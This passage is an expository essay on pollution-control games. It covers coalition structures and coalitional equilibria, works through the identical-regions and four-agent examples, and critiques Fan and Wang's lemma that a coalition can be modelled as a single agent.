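# Coalitions in pollution-control games: which ones form, and when a coalition can be treated as one agent

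## The pollution game and the ways players can group

A pollution-control game is a game-theoretic model of several players who share a pollutant. The players are usually countries and the pollutant a greenhouse gas, though the same mathematics applies to factories along a river. Each player chooses how much to emit and keeps the gains from its own emissions, while the harm falls on everyone. No world government can order a sovereign country to cut back, so cooperation depends on voluntary agreements, and economists use these games to predict which agreements will form. Finus (2008), *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, traces the field to a few papers from 1989 to 1994.

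### Emissions, revenue and damage

Write eᵢ for the emissions of player i, and E for total pollution: the emissions of all players plus whatever had built up before. The welfare of player i is then

wᵢ = uᵢ(eᵢ) − dᵢ(E).

The first term, uᵢ, is the revenue function, which gives the player's gain from its own emissions before any damage. For a country, this is roughly the output that burning fuel makes possible, and Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, identify it with the country's GDP. The second term, dᵢ, is the damage function, which gives the player's loss from everyone's pollution, including its own.

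Fan and Wang (2025), in *The w-value*, assume that revenue rises with emissions, but each further unit adds less than the one before (the function is strictly concave). They also assume that damage rises with total pollution, and each further unit adds more than the one before (strictly convex). A review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, describes these functions as typical of the field.

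A player that counts only its own damage will raise its emissions until the last unit brings in just as much revenue as it costs that player in damage. With a prime for the effect of one more unit, the condition is

u′ᵢ(eᵢ) = d′ᵢ(E).

When every player meets this condition at once, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing its own emissions alone. The emissions that maximise the welfare of all n players together satisfy a different condition:

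u′ᵢ(eᵢ) = d′₁(E) + d′₂(E) + … + d′ₙ(E).

The right-hand side now includes everyone's damage. If four identical countries each lose 1 from every unit of pollution, a country acting alone emits until its last unit is worth only 1 to it, even though that unit causes a total loss of 4.

Total pollution in the Nash equilibrium is therefore higher than the efficient total. If the efficient total were the same or higher, every country's marginal revenue would have to be higher than in the Nash equilibrium. Every country would then emit less, which contradicts the assumption that the total is no lower. Efficiency does not always require every country to cut, however. A country that suffers nearly all of the damage already takes nearly all of it into account, and once the others have cut, it may be efficient for that country to emit slightly more.

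### Coalitions and coalition structures

Players can do better than this by agreeing on their emissions, and a group that does so is called a coalition. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra 2001) defines a coalition by a binding agreement on what each member will contribute. A player that makes no agreement counts as a coalition of one, or singleton, though Finus uses "coalition" only for groups of two or more.

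A coalition structure is a partition of the players into groups, so each player belongs to exactly one group, possibly alone. Three countries A, B and C have five possible coalition structures. All three can stay alone, one pair (A and B, A and C, or B and C) can join while the third country stays alone, or all three can join together. The grand coalition contains every player. A partial coalition contains at least two players but leaves out at least one.

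The number of structures grows very fast with the number of players. Four players can form 15 structures, which can be counted by looking at who shares a group with one player, D. If D is alone, the other three can arrange themselves in 5 ways. If D has one partner, there are 3 choices of partner and 2 arrangements of the remaining pair, which makes 6. Two partners give 3 more structures, and the grand coalition is the last. LibreTexts' *Bell Numbers* generalizes this argument, building the count for each number of players from the counts for all smaller numbers. Five players have 52 structures, six have 203 and ten have 115,975, according to *Bell or exponential numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Finus reports results from a climate model with twelve world regions, which can form 4,213,597 structures.

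Modellers reduce the number of possible coalition structures in two ways. The first is to allow only one agreement, with every non-member on its own, which is the base case in the models Finus surveys. Ten players then have 1,014 possible structures. The second is to make the players identical, so that only the sizes of the groups matter, which leaves ten players with 42 possible sets of group sizes. With both restrictions, only the number of members remains to be found. The first restriction rules out rival regional treaties, and the second leaves out the question of which countries join. Chander and Tulkens complain that the habit of assuming identical players has led authors to report the number of signatories but not the resulting state of the economy or the environment.

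A further assumption, transferable utility, lets a modeller assign a coalition a single total welfare. It holds that welfare is measured in money and that players can transfer it to each other one for one. A coalition can then choose the emissions that maximise its total and decide how to divide it afterwards. Fan and Wang adopt the assumption because they measure everyone's welfare in money, but it also requires countries to be able and willing to pay one another. In Finus's base case, members maximise their total but make no payments, and a country that can cut emissions cheaply and suffers little damage from pollution can end up worse off inside the treaty than with no treaty.

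### The identical-regions example

Ray and Vohra use an example that is simple enough to solve by hand. There are n identical regions, and the example counts abatement, the amount by which a region cuts its emissions below the level it would choose if pollution did no harm. A region that abates z pays a cost of z²/2. Every region gains 1 from each unit of abatement, whoever carries it out. With Z for the total abatement of all regions, the payoff of a region is

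Z − z²/2.

This example is a special case of the pollution game in which damage rises in a straight line, whereas Fan and Wang require a curve. When a region cuts z units, its revenue falls short of its peak by z²/2, and each unit of pollution lowers every region's welfare by 1. If Z is the total cut by all regions, a region's welfare is Z − z²/2 plus a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choice. Each additional unit of pollution does the same harm however much there is already, so the best choice for a region or a coalition does not depend on what the others do. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it also removes leakage, the rise in outsiders' emissions when a coalition cuts its own, so the example somewhat overstates how well partial coalitions do.

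Now take a coalition with s members. Because costs rise with the square of abatement, the cheapest way to reach any given total is to share it equally: two members that abate 1 and 3 pay 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 between them, while two that abate 2 each pay 4. So every member abates the same amount, z. One more unit from any member brings a gain of 1 to each of the s members, hence s in all, and costs that member z. The coalition should go on abating until the two are equal, which gives

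z = s.

Each member of a coalition of size s abates s. The coalition as a whole abates s², at a cost of s²/2 per member. If the structure consists of m coalitions with sizes s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, total abatement is the sum of the squared sizes, and a member of coalition i receives

(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²) − sᵢ²/2.

For four regions, the formula gives these results:

| Coalition structure | Total abatement | Payoff per region | Sum of payoffs |
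|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions alone | 4 | 3.5 | 14 |
| One pair, two alone | 6 | 4 in the pair, 5.5 alone | 19 |
| Two pairs | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Three together, one alone | 10 | 5.5 in the three, 9.5 alone | 26 |
| Grand coalition | 16 | 8 | 32 |

Each region gets 3.5 if all stay alone and 8 if all cooperate, so the grand coalition more than doubles everyone's payoff. Its total of 32 is well above that of any other structure. But the highest payoff in the table, 9.5, goes to a region that stays out while the other three work together. Within any structure, the sum of squares is the same for every region because abatement benefits all of them equally. Only the cost term differs, so the regions in the smallest coalition do best.

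Each region gains more from cooperation as the number of regions grows. With n regions, each gets n − 1/2 when all act alone and n²/2 in the grand coalition, a gain of (n − 1)²/2. The gain per region is 0.5 with two regions, 4.5 with four, and 40.5 with ten.

The economist Scott Barrett had earlier used the same game with two more parameters, a benefit w from each unit of abatement and a cost of cq²/2 for abating q. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, sets out his model with ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25. Each country earns 3,800 without an agreement and 20,000 under full cooperation. In Ray and Vohra's version, each of ten regions earns 9.5 and 50. Barrett's payoffs are 400 times as large, and 400 is w²/c, so the two parameters only rescale the payoffs. A small w or a large c can make the stakes trivial, but the parameters cannot change which coalitions are worth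 joining.

### Two questions and two traditions

The table doesn't show which coalition structure will form. If the regions could vote on a whole structure, they would all choose the grand coalition over four singletons, because each would get 8 instead of 3.5. But each region decides for itself whether to join, and each would prefer to be the one that stays out and gets 9.5. Judgements about these models depend on two questions, the first of which is how to predict the coalition structure.

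The other question is when a coalition can be treated as a single agent. Setting z = s assumes that the coalition acts as one player maximising its members' total welfare, but a member can gain by abating less than this requires. In the grand coalition of four, each region abates 4 and gets 8. A region that quietly abated only 1 would reduce total abatement from 16 to 13 and its own cost from 8 to 0.5, leaving it with 12.5. Ray and Vohra exclude this by definition, since their coalitions rest on binding agreements. Fan and Wang present a proof that a coalition may be treated as a single agent, which they write that earlier authors had assumed without proving. Their proof concerns coalitions that already seek to maximise their members' total welfare, so it leaves open whether members with their own interests would behave that way and when a model may assume that they do.

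The literature has split into two camps on which coalitions form. The cooperative tradition looks for a way to divide the welfare that the grand coalition can produce so that no group has a reason to leave. *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Tulkens and Chander, 1997) gave the tradition its founding result by showing that such a division exists if a group that leaves expects all the others to act alone. The set of these divisions is called the gamma-core. This tradition therefore tends to predict the grand coalition.

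Researchers in the non-cooperative tradition study whether an individual country would rather be in or out of a coalition. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection*, found that only a small number of countries decide to cooperate, though payments between countries can enlarge the group. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that agreements without an outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share the resource. Grabisch and colleagues note that the stable coalition in the early papers typically has two or three members.

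Finus points out that the names of the camps are misleading. Textbooks reserve cooperative game theory for situations where a third party can enforce agreements, but both camps ask whether members would want to leave, and both assume that those who stay will maximise their joint welfare and keep their word. Both also treat the coalition as one player in the emissions game, against outsiders who act individually. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, traced the disagreement to two different notions of what makes a group stable. In the four-region table, a region gets 8 in the grand coalition. If it leaves, it gets 9.5 if the other three stay together, as Carraro and Siniscalco assume, but 3.5 if they split up, as Chander and Tulkens assume. With the same payoff table, whether the region expects to gain by leaving therefore depends on how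 it expects the others to respond.

Finus prefers the non-cooperative approach, largely because a theory that keeps predicting full cooperation cannot explain why there is so little of it. Chander and Tulkens reply that the non-cooperative test explains only why some coalitions fail to form, and little about how the stable ones form. Ray and Vohra were dissatisfied with both approaches because each assumes how the remaining players will react. In their model, the remaining players choose their groups in their own interest. In the example, once a region has left for good, the other three are better off staying together, because they get 5.5 each if they do and 3.5 each if they break up.

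## Defining a coalition's welfare and solving for emissions

The rule that gave each coalition's abatement in the identical-regions example also works when players differ and damages rise at an increasing rate. Each coalition's best choice then depends on what everyone else emits, so the modeller has to solve for all players at once.

### Coalition welfare and the emissions that maximise it

The welfare of a coalition is its members' summed revenue minus their summed damage:

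W = Σ uᵢ(eᵢ) − Σ dᵢ(E).

Both sums run over the members only, but E is total pollution, including outsiders' emissions. Chander and Tulkens point out that this makes the problem one of externalities, meaning effects on others that the emitter does not pay for.

Fan and Wang find the best emissions in two steps. The first takes the coalition's combined emissions as fixed and divides them among the members. The damage is the same whichever member emits a unit, so the coalition should divide emissions to earn the most revenue. If a little more pollution would earn one member 5 per unit and another only 3, the coalition gains by shifting emissions from the second to the first. These gains end only when marginal revenue is the same for every member.

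The second step is to choose the combined total. One more unit earns this common marginal revenue, but it also raises E by one unit, which harms every member at the same time. The coalition should therefore expand its emissions until, for every member i,

u′ᵢ(eᵢ) = Σ d′ₖ(E),

where the sum runs over all members k, including i. For a coalition of one, this is the condition for a player acting alone. For the grand coalition, it is the condition for efficiency.

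Members' damages add up because the harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does to one country doesn't reduce the harm it does to another. Chander and Tulkens connect this to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public goods, which implies that an efficient outcome requires the participation of everyone affected. The coalition's emissions also harm outsiders, but the coalition ignores those losses because W doesn't include them. Chander and Tulkens ask why a group that seeks efficiency among its members wouldn't also negotiate with outsiders to reach an agreement that is better for both. The formula doesn't explain this, because it takes the coalition structure as given.

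### The coalitional equilibrium

Each coalition's best choice depends on E, which in turn depends on every coalition's choice. A coalitional equilibrium is a set of emissions at which each coalition maximises its members' total welfare, taking the emissions of the others as given. Finus, von Mouche and Rundshagen, in *On Uniqueness of Coalitional Equilibria*, define it as a Nash equilibrium of a new game in which the coalitions are the players. Each of these "meta-players" chooses emissions for each of its members. If every player is alone, the new game is the original game, and if all have joined the grand coalition, the equilibrium is the choice that maximises total welfare.

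"Taking the emissions of the others as given" means that all coalitions choose at the same time. Grabisch and colleagues list some models in which the coalition moves first and can take the outsiders' response into account. In Fan and Wang's formula for the worth of a coalition that leaves the grand coalition, outsiders also respond to its choice, but the values Fan and Wang calculate come from simultaneous choices.

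Models of coalition formation usually have two stages. Players first choose their coalitions, and the coalitions then choose emissions. A player deciding whether to join a coalition has to know its payoff in each case, which it can't if the second stage has two equilibria with different payoffs. According to Finus and colleagues, earlier authors had either assumed that the equilibrium was unique or used examples simple enough to check that it was.

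An equilibrium exists for every coalition structure if each player chooses emissions from a closed and bounded range and each player's welfare is continuous and jointly concave in everyone's emissions. Concavity in each player's emissions separately is not enough, because a coalition changes several players' emissions at once. Finus and colleagues prove that every structure has exactly one equilibrium if revenue is strictly concave, damage is increasing and convex, both are differentiable, and a unit of pollution counts the same whoever emits it.

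A given coalition structure has only one equilibrium. Suppose it had two, with more total pollution in the second. Marginal damages would then be at least as high in the second, so each player's marginal revenue would have to be at least as high too, and each would emit no more than in the first. But then total pollution could not be higher in the second. The two equilibria must therefore have the same total, and because the total determines what each player emits, they are identical.

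The same reasoning gives a procedure for finding the equilibrium:

1. Pick a trial value for total pollution, E.
2. For each coalition, add up the members' marginal damages at that value.
3. For each member, find the emissions at which its marginal revenue equals that sum.
4. Add up everyone's emissions and any pollution already present. If the result is above the trial value, try a higher one; if it is below, try a lower one.

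A higher trial value never leads to higher emissions in step 3, so there is only one value at which the two totals agree.

With quadratic functions, a formula replaces the search. Grabisch and colleagues give each country a revenue of αᵢeᵢ − eᵢ²/2. Of the n countries, k are vulnerable and suffer damage of βE²/2, while the rest suffer none. Take a coalition of s members, ℓ of them vulnerable, with all other countries alone. Each member emits αᵢ − ℓβE, each vulnerable outsider emits αᵢ − βE, and each invulnerable outsider emits αᵢ. With A for the sum of all the αᵢ, adding these up and solving for E gives

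E = A / (1 + β(sℓ + k − ℓ)).

An invulnerable member therefore cuts its emissions by ℓβE, as much as its vulnerable partners do, although it gains nothing from the cut itself. An invulnerable outsider emits the same amount whatever the coalition does, so any leakage comes from vulnerable outsiders. With four countries, two of them vulnerable, every αᵢ = 1 and β = 0.1, total emissions are 3.33 if all countries act alone, 3.08 if one vulnerable and one invulnerable country form a coalition, and 2.86 if the two vulnerable countries do. If the two invulnerable countries form a coalition, the total stays at 3.33 because neither suffers damage from emissions.

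### A four-agent example

Fan and Wang's example has four agents with different revenue and damage functions and no pollution at the start:

| Agent | Revenue | Marginal revenue | Damage | Marginal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 6√e₁ | 3/√e₁ | E² | 2E |
| 2 | 6 + 2√e₂ | 1/√e₂ | 2E² | 4E |
| 3 | 5 + 3∛e₃ | 1/(∛e₃)² | 3E² | 6E |
| 4 | 8 + 4√e₄ | 2/√e₄ | E³ | 3E² |

Agent 1 earns the most from emitting, and at high levels of pollution it also suffers the least from one more unit. These revenue functions are infinitely steep at zero, so they don't quite meet the conditions of Finus and colleagues. The argument that there is only one equilibrium still works, because every agent always chooses to emit something.

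When all four agents act alone, each sets its marginal revenue equal to its own marginal damage. For agent 1, 3/√e₁ = 2E, so e₁ = 9/(4E²). The other three conditions give e₂ = 1/(16E²), e₃ = 1/(6E)^1.5 and e₄ = 4/(9E⁴). These four emissions must sum to E. Their sum is 2.83 when E = 1 and 0.63 when E = 2, and it equals E at E = 1.380. Agent 1 then emits 1.182, or 86% of the total, and agents 2, 3 and 4 emit 0.033, 0.042 and 0.123. Total welfare is 24.284.

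In the grand coalition, all four agents face the same sum of marginal damages, 2E + 4E + 6E + 3E² = 12E + 3E². The solution is E = 0.452, where that sum is 6.037. Agent 1 now emits (3/6.037)² = 0.247, about a fifth of what it emitted alone. Total welfare rises to 33.545, which appears as 33.544 in the table below because of rounding.

Agent 3 emits more in the grand coalition than alone, 0.067 instead of 0.042. When the agents act alone, agent 3 stops emitting at the point where another unit would earn it 8.28, while agent 1 continues until another unit would earn it only 2.76. In the grand coalition, that figure is 6.037 for every agent, so agent 3 can emit a little more and agent 1 has to cut a lot.

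Fan and Wang solved the model for all 15 coalition structures. Agents not listed in a coalition are alone.

| Coalitions | Total emissions | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.380 | 14.620 | 2.556 | 0.333 | 6.775 | 24.284 |
| {3,4} | 1.337 | 14.945 | 2.800 | 0.459 | 6.209 | 24.413 |
| {2,3} | 1.364 | 14.740 | 2.427 | 0.234 | 6.898 | 24.299 |
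| {2,4} | 1.340 | 14.920 | 2.594 | 0.671 | 6.338 | 24.523 |
| {2,3,4} | 1.320 | 15.079 | 2.626 | 0.475 | 6.137 | 24.317 |
| {1,2} | 0.944 | 12.285 | 4.569 | 3.585 | 10.148 | 30.587 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 0.721 | 13.644 | 5.424 | 4.679 | 8.986 | 32.733 |
| {1,3} | 0.918 | 11.609 | 4.860 | 3.580 | 10.393 | 30.442 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 0.680 | 12.848 | 5.563 | 4.900 | 9.634 | 32.945 |
| {1,4} | 0.896 | 13.485 | 4.954 | 3.887 | 9.187 | 31.513 |
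| {1,4}, {2,3} | 0.868 | 13.755 | 4.725 | 3.760 | 9.350 | 31.590 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.876 | 10.946 | 4.657 | 3.625 | 10.806 | 30.034 |
| {1,2,4} | 0.651 | 13.051 | 5.538 | 5.245 | 9.268 | 33.102 |
| {1,3,4} | 0.606 | 12.657 | 6.090 | 5.128 | 9.122 | 32.997 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 0.452 | 12.778 | 5.923 | 5.609 | 9.233 | 33.544 |

### Who joins matters more than how many

With identical regions, only the sizes of the coalitions affected the outcome. Here, total welfare depends mostly on whether agent 1 has joined a coalition. It is between 24.284 and 24.523 in the five structures where agent 1 is alone, and at least 30.034 in the other ten. The three-member coalition {2,3,4} raises total welfare by only 0.033, while the pair {1,4} raises it by 7.229.

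Agents 3 and 4 can't change much by joining because they emit only 0.165 together when acting alone. Joining cuts this to 0.042, but the other two agents respond to the cleaner air by emitting more, which cancels about 65% of the cut. Total emissions fall from 1.380 to 1.337, and welfare rises by 0.129. If agent 4 joins with agent 1 instead, agent 1, which emits most of the pollution, has to take agent 4's damage into account. At the pollution level when every agent acts alone, this raises the marginal damage agent 1 considers from 2.76 to 8.47.

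Total welfare also depends on how the cuts are shared. Pollution is slightly lower under the coalition {1,2,3} than under {1,4} (0.876 against 0.896), but total welfare is also lower, by about 1.5. The three members cut their emissions until the marginal benefit of emitting is 10.5 for each of them, while agent 4 raises its emissions from 0.123 to 0.756, where its marginal benefit is only 2.3. Agent 4 responds so strongly because its damage is cubic, which makes its marginal damage fall quickly as pollution falls.

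Fan and Wang prove that total emissions fall whenever some agents form coalitions, and that any agent still alone emits more and is better off. They also state that agents who cooperate emit less than they did alone, but their table of emissions contradicts this. In {1,4}, agent 4 emits 0.227, up from 0.123, because agent 1's large cut makes each additional unit of pollution much less harmful. With a single coalition, the members' combined emissions must fall, since the total falls while the outsiders emit more. With two coalitions, the combined emissions of one of them can rise. When {1,2} and {3,4} form together, agents 3 and 4 emit 0.186 between them, compared with 0.165 when everyone is alone.

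Agent 1 loses from joining any coalition. In the grand coalition, its revenue falls by 3.54 and its damage by only 1.70, so its welfare drops from 14.620 to 12.778. Each of the others gains at least 2.4. Agent 1 would therefore need a payment to join, and the gain of 9.261 in total welfare is more than enough to fund one.

### When damages are linear

With linear damages, as in the identical-regions example, the right-hand side of the first-order condition does not contain E, so the modeller can solve for one coalition at a time. The uniqueness result still holds because linear functions are convex.

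*The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) gives an example with three identical countries, each with welfare √eᵢ − E + 1/4. A country alone sets 1/(2√eᵢ) = 1 and emits 1/4. If two countries join, each sets 1/(2√eᵢ) = 2 and emits 1/16, while the third still emits 1/4. The two members get 1/8 each, up from 0 when all are alone, and the outsider gets 3/8. In the grand coalition, each country emits 1/36 and gets 1/3.

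Whether damage functions are linear or curved can change the results considerably. If each damage function in the four-agent example were a straight line with the slope it has in the all-alone equilibrium, total emissions with everyone alone would still be 1.380. But {3,4} would reduce them to 1.254 instead of 1.337, {1,4} to 0.256 instead of 0.896, and the grand coalition to 0.038 instead of 0.452. Part of the difference comes from the absence of leakage, and the rest from the coalitions cutting their own emissions further because marginal damage no longer falls as pollution falls.

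### When the source of the pollution matters

Greenhouse gases mix evenly in the atmosphere, so a unit does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but where sulphur lands depends on the wind. *The acid rain game as a resource allocation process* (Kaitala, Maler and Tulkens, 1993) models cooperation between Finland, Russia and Estonia, where each country's damage comes from the sulphur deposited there.

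To allow for this, let aᵢⱼ be the share of country j's emissions that lands in country i. Country i's damage then depends on its own deposits, Qᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼeⱼ, where the sum runs over all emitting countries j. For each member j, the condition becomes

u′ⱼ(eⱼ) = Σ aᵢⱼ d′ᵢ(Qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the members i of the coalition. Members no longer share one marginal revenue, because a unit from one member can do the coalition more harm than a unit from another.

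Suppose half of country A's sulphur lands in A and half in B, while all of B's stays in B, and each unit deposited does damage of 1. Alone, A counts damage of 0.5 per unit it emits and B counts 1. In a coalition, A also counts the damage to B, which raises its figure to 1, while B's is unchanged, so only A cuts further. If the other half of A's sulphur fell on an outsider instead, the coalition would count only 0.5 per unit from A. A coalition therefore allows more emissions from members whose pollution lands outside it.

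The modeller must also solve for the deposits in every country at once instead of a single total. Finus and colleagues cover a simpler case, in which each source's weight is the same for all victims. Their proof also requires equal weights within each coalition. When different sources harm different countries, their theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

### When members' welfare has different weights

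So far, a gain of 1 has counted the same whichever member received it. A coalition could instead give member i a weight μᵢ and maximise Σ μᵢ[uᵢ(eᵢ) − dᵢ(E)]. The condition for member i is then

μᵢu′ᵢ(eᵢ) = Σ μₖd′ₖ(E).

Doubling a member's weight doubles the value the coalition places on that member's revenue, but also gives more weight to that member's damage. In the four-agent grand coalition, giving agent 1 twice the weight of the others raises its emissions from 0.247 to 0.461 and its welfare from 12.778 to 13.757. Total emissions rise to 0.563, and the unweighted sum of welfare falls to 33.13.

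A coalition that cannot pay a member can favour it with a larger weight, but this can lower the coalition's unweighted total. Giving agent 1 the 14.620 it gets when everyone acts alone would require a weight about 5.3 times that of each other agent, and the unweighted total would fall from 33.544 under equal weights to about 31.2. With transferable utility, the members do better to keep equal weights and pay agent 1 the 1.842 it loses under them.

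## Checking that a coalition can be modelled as one agent

The conditions for a coalitional equilibrium give every member's emissions separately. Treating the coalition as one agent replaces the members with a single player that has one revenue function, one damage function and one choice, the coalition's combined emissions. In Lemma 1 of their paper, Fan and Wang prove that this player's revenue rises with its emissions at a decreasing rate and its damage rises with total pollution at an increasing rate, as an individual agent's do. Without these properties, a coalition structure can have several equilibria or none.

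### The proof of Lemma 1

Write S for the coalition's combined emissions. The coalition's revenue function, U, is the most that its members can earn between them from that total:

U(S) = the largest Σ uᵢ(eᵢ) for which Σ eᵢ = S.

At the best split, every member has the same marginal revenue, which Fan and Wang call λ. They assume that a member's marginal revenue grows without limit as its emissions approach zero (an Inada condition), so every member emits something and the equality holds for all of them.

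Now let the coalition emit slightly more. Whichever member uses the extra emissions earns λ per unit. The coalition may also want to rearrange its other emissions, but a very small shift between members with equal marginal revenues leaves their total revenue unchanged. This is a case of the envelope theorem, and it gives

U′(S) = λ.

Every member's marginal revenue is positive, so the coalition's is too.

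For the curvature, let rᵢ be the share of an extra unit that goes to member i, and u″ᵢ the rate at which that member's marginal revenue changes as it emits more. The member's marginal revenue then changes by u″ᵢrᵢ. All the marginal revenues have to stay equal to U′, so they all change by the same amount, U″. Hence U″ = u″ᵢrᵢ for every member, or rᵢ = U″/u″ᵢ. The shares add up to 1, which gives

U″(S) = 1 / Σ (1/u″ᵢ).

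Every u″ᵢ is negative, so U″ is negative, and the coalition's marginal revenue falls as it emits more.

Damage is simpler because all members face the same pollution, E. The coalition's damage is the sum of the members' damages, D(E) = Σ dᵢ(E). Its slope and curvature are the sums of the members' slopes and curvatures, and all of these are positive.

The formula for U″ also implies that a coalition's marginal revenue falls more slowly than a member's would if that member took the whole extra unit itself. In the identical-regions example, abating Z costs one region Z²/2 but costs four regions together only Z²/8. The grand coalition abates 16 units at a total cost of 32, or 8 per region.

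### Agents 1 and 2 as one player

In Fan and Wang's four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 have revenues of 10 + 6√e₁ and 6 + 2√e₂. Their marginal revenues, 3/√e₁ and 1/√e₂, are equal when agent 1 emits nine times as much as agent 2. Agent 1 therefore emits 0.9S and agent 2 emits 0.1S, and their combined revenue is

U(S) = 16 + 6√(0.9S) + 2√(0.1S) = 16 + √(40S).

The 40 is 6² + 2², the sum of the squared coefficients on the square roots, and the same rule works for any set of square-root revenues. Adding agent 4, whose revenue is 8 + 4√e₄, makes the coalition's revenue 24 + √(56S), with emissions split 9 to 1 to 4 among agents 1, 2 and 4. The damages of agents 1 and 2, E² and 2E², add up to 3E².

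A modeller can now replace agents 1 and 2 with a single player who has revenue 16 + √(40S) and damage 3E² and plays against agents 3 and 4. This player emits until its marginal revenue, √(10/S), equals its marginal damage, 6E, so S = 5/(18E²). Adding the emissions of agents 3 and 4 and solving gives E = 0.944 and S = 0.311. Splitting S 9 to 1 gives 0.280 for agent 1 and 0.031 for agent 2, as in Fan and Wang's table, and the player's welfare of 16.85 matches the two agents' total there.

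The merged function already includes the gain from a better split. When everyone acts alone, agent 1 emits 36 times as much as agent 2. If the two agents divided the same combined emissions 9 to 1, they would earn 0.085 more.

A merged revenue function does not always have the same form as its members' functions. Agent 3's revenue contains a cube root, so when it joins agent 1, the best split depends on the total. Agent 1 emits 3.3 times as much as agent 3 if agents 2 and 4 stay alone, and 3.9 times as much if they form a pair. The combined revenue of agents 1 and 3 is neither a square-root nor a cube-root function of S, though Lemma 1 still guarantees its shape. Similarly, Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007) point out in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules* that the single consumer who represents a group may have a different class of utility function from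 every member.

### What the lemma takes for granted

Fan and Wang infer from Lemma 1 that a coalition acts as a single agent from when it forms until it dissolves. This does not follow, because the lemma takes the coalition's joint aim as given. The paper's first assumption is that every coalition maximises its members' total welfare while every agent maximises its own. These aims conflict in the coalition {1,2}. If agent 1 emitted one unit more than the coalition chose, it would gain 5.67 and suffer only 1.89 in damage. The pair would gain nothing in total, because agent 2 would lose the difference.

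Payments in money make the joint aim more plausible, because when a plan raises the members' total welfare, they can divide the gain so that each of them prefers the plan. Without payments, agents 1 and 2 would want different emissions, and a change in their bargaining power would change what the coalition does. In Fan and Wang's welfare functions, a payment doesn't change how much a country would pay for cleaner air. Transferable utility can hold even if payments do change this, but only if the paying country's willingness to pay falls by as much as the receiving country's rises. Otherwise, the coalition's damage function would depend on which country had the money.

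The agreement also has to be binding. If the other agents kept their emissions fixed, agent 1 could gain 0.96 by raising its own from 0.280 to about 0.91, so it has a reason to comply only if it would lose more than that by breaking the agreement. A binding agreement can still be unprofitable. Agents 1 and 2 get 16.85 as a coalition, which is less than the 17.18 they get when everyone acts alone.

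To find the best split, the coalition has to know its members' revenue functions. If agent 2 falsely claimed that its revenue was 6 + 4√e₂, the coalition would divide emissions 9 to 4 between agents 1 and 2. With total emissions unchanged, agent 2 would emit 0.096 instead of 0.031. Before any payments, agent 2 would earn 0.27 more and agent 1 would earn 0.39 less.

If the damage is uncertain, the members also need to agree on the probabilities. Hara and colleagues describe common beliefs as crucial for treating their group as one decision-maker. For example, suppose a unit of pollution will cost country A 3 and country B 6 if the climate is sensitive, but only 1 and 2 if it is not. A thinks there is an 80% chance that the climate is sensitive, and B thinks 20%. Their expected losses are 2.6 and 2.8, which add up to 5.4. A single agent bearing both losses would expect 5.4 if it thought the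 chance was 40%. If the two countries swapped stakes and kept their opinions, the implied chance would be 60%, so the coalition's "belief" would change even though neither country had learned anything.

### Whether earlier work lacked a proof

Fan and Wang give Chander and Wooders (2007) and Chander's *Subgame Perfect Cooperation in an Extensive Game* (2010) as examples of work that assumed, without proof, that a coalition can be treated as one agent. The 2010 paper does present this premise as a starting idea, but economists had worked out the mathematics of merging a group's members decades earlier, mostly for consumers.

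Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, proved that a community does not generally have preferences like those of one consumer, because its purchases depend on how income is distributed among its members. However, a family that always redistributes its income to maximise a shared welfare function does behave like one consumer, and its preferences have the usual regular shape. A coalition that divides emissions among its members to maximise revenue does the same with emissions. Varian (1981), in *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, extended the idea, under certain conditions, to governments that rely on instruments such as commodity taxes. One condition is that the government keeps maximising the same welfare function. A coalition without payments between members might not do this if their bargaining power kept changing.

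In 1953, W. M. Gorman found another condition under which a group can be modelled as one agent, and it doesn't require anyone to redistribute income optimally. If all members would spend an extra unit of income in the same way, moving income between them leaves the group's total purchases unchanged. Fan and Wang's welfare functions meet this condition because each member's welfare rises one for one with money, so payments between members don't affect the coalition's best emissions.

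Fan and Wang's formula for U″ follows from a 1968 rule that Hara and colleagues credit to Robert Wilson. When a group shares risk, its risk tolerance, −U′/U″, is the sum of its members' risk tolerances, −u′ᵢ/u″ᵢ. If all members have equal weight, every u′ᵢ equals U′, so dividing both sides by −U′ gives the formula, 1/U″ = Σ (1/u″ᵢ). Bank and Kramkov (2013), in *The stochastic field of aggregate utilities and its saddle conjugate*, find that merging smooth, increasing and strictly concave functions produces another function with the same properties. They call the basic regularity properties of such merged functions "well-known".

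Concavity also has a shorter proof that needs neither derivatives nor the Inada condition. For any two different totals, the average of their best splits is a split of the average total. Because every member's revenue is strictly concave, this average split earns more than the average of the revenues from the two original splits. The best split of the average total earns at least as much as the average split, so U is strictly concave.

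Finus, van Mouche and Rundshagen (2005), in *Uniqueness of coalitional equilibria*, also gave existence and uniqueness results and applied them to a public good game, two years before the paper by Chander that Fan and Wang cite. In their later paper, Finus and colleagues have the coalition choose a list of emissions, one for each member, instead of using a merged revenue function. The coalition's payoff is strictly concave in that list if revenues are strictly concave and damages are convex.

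Lemma 1 is therefore a convenient statement of a standard result, and it fills a gap only in the two works that Fan and Wang name. Neither Fan and Wang nor the aggregation theorists prove that members with their own interests will pursue the group's objective.

### Where the one-player rule came from

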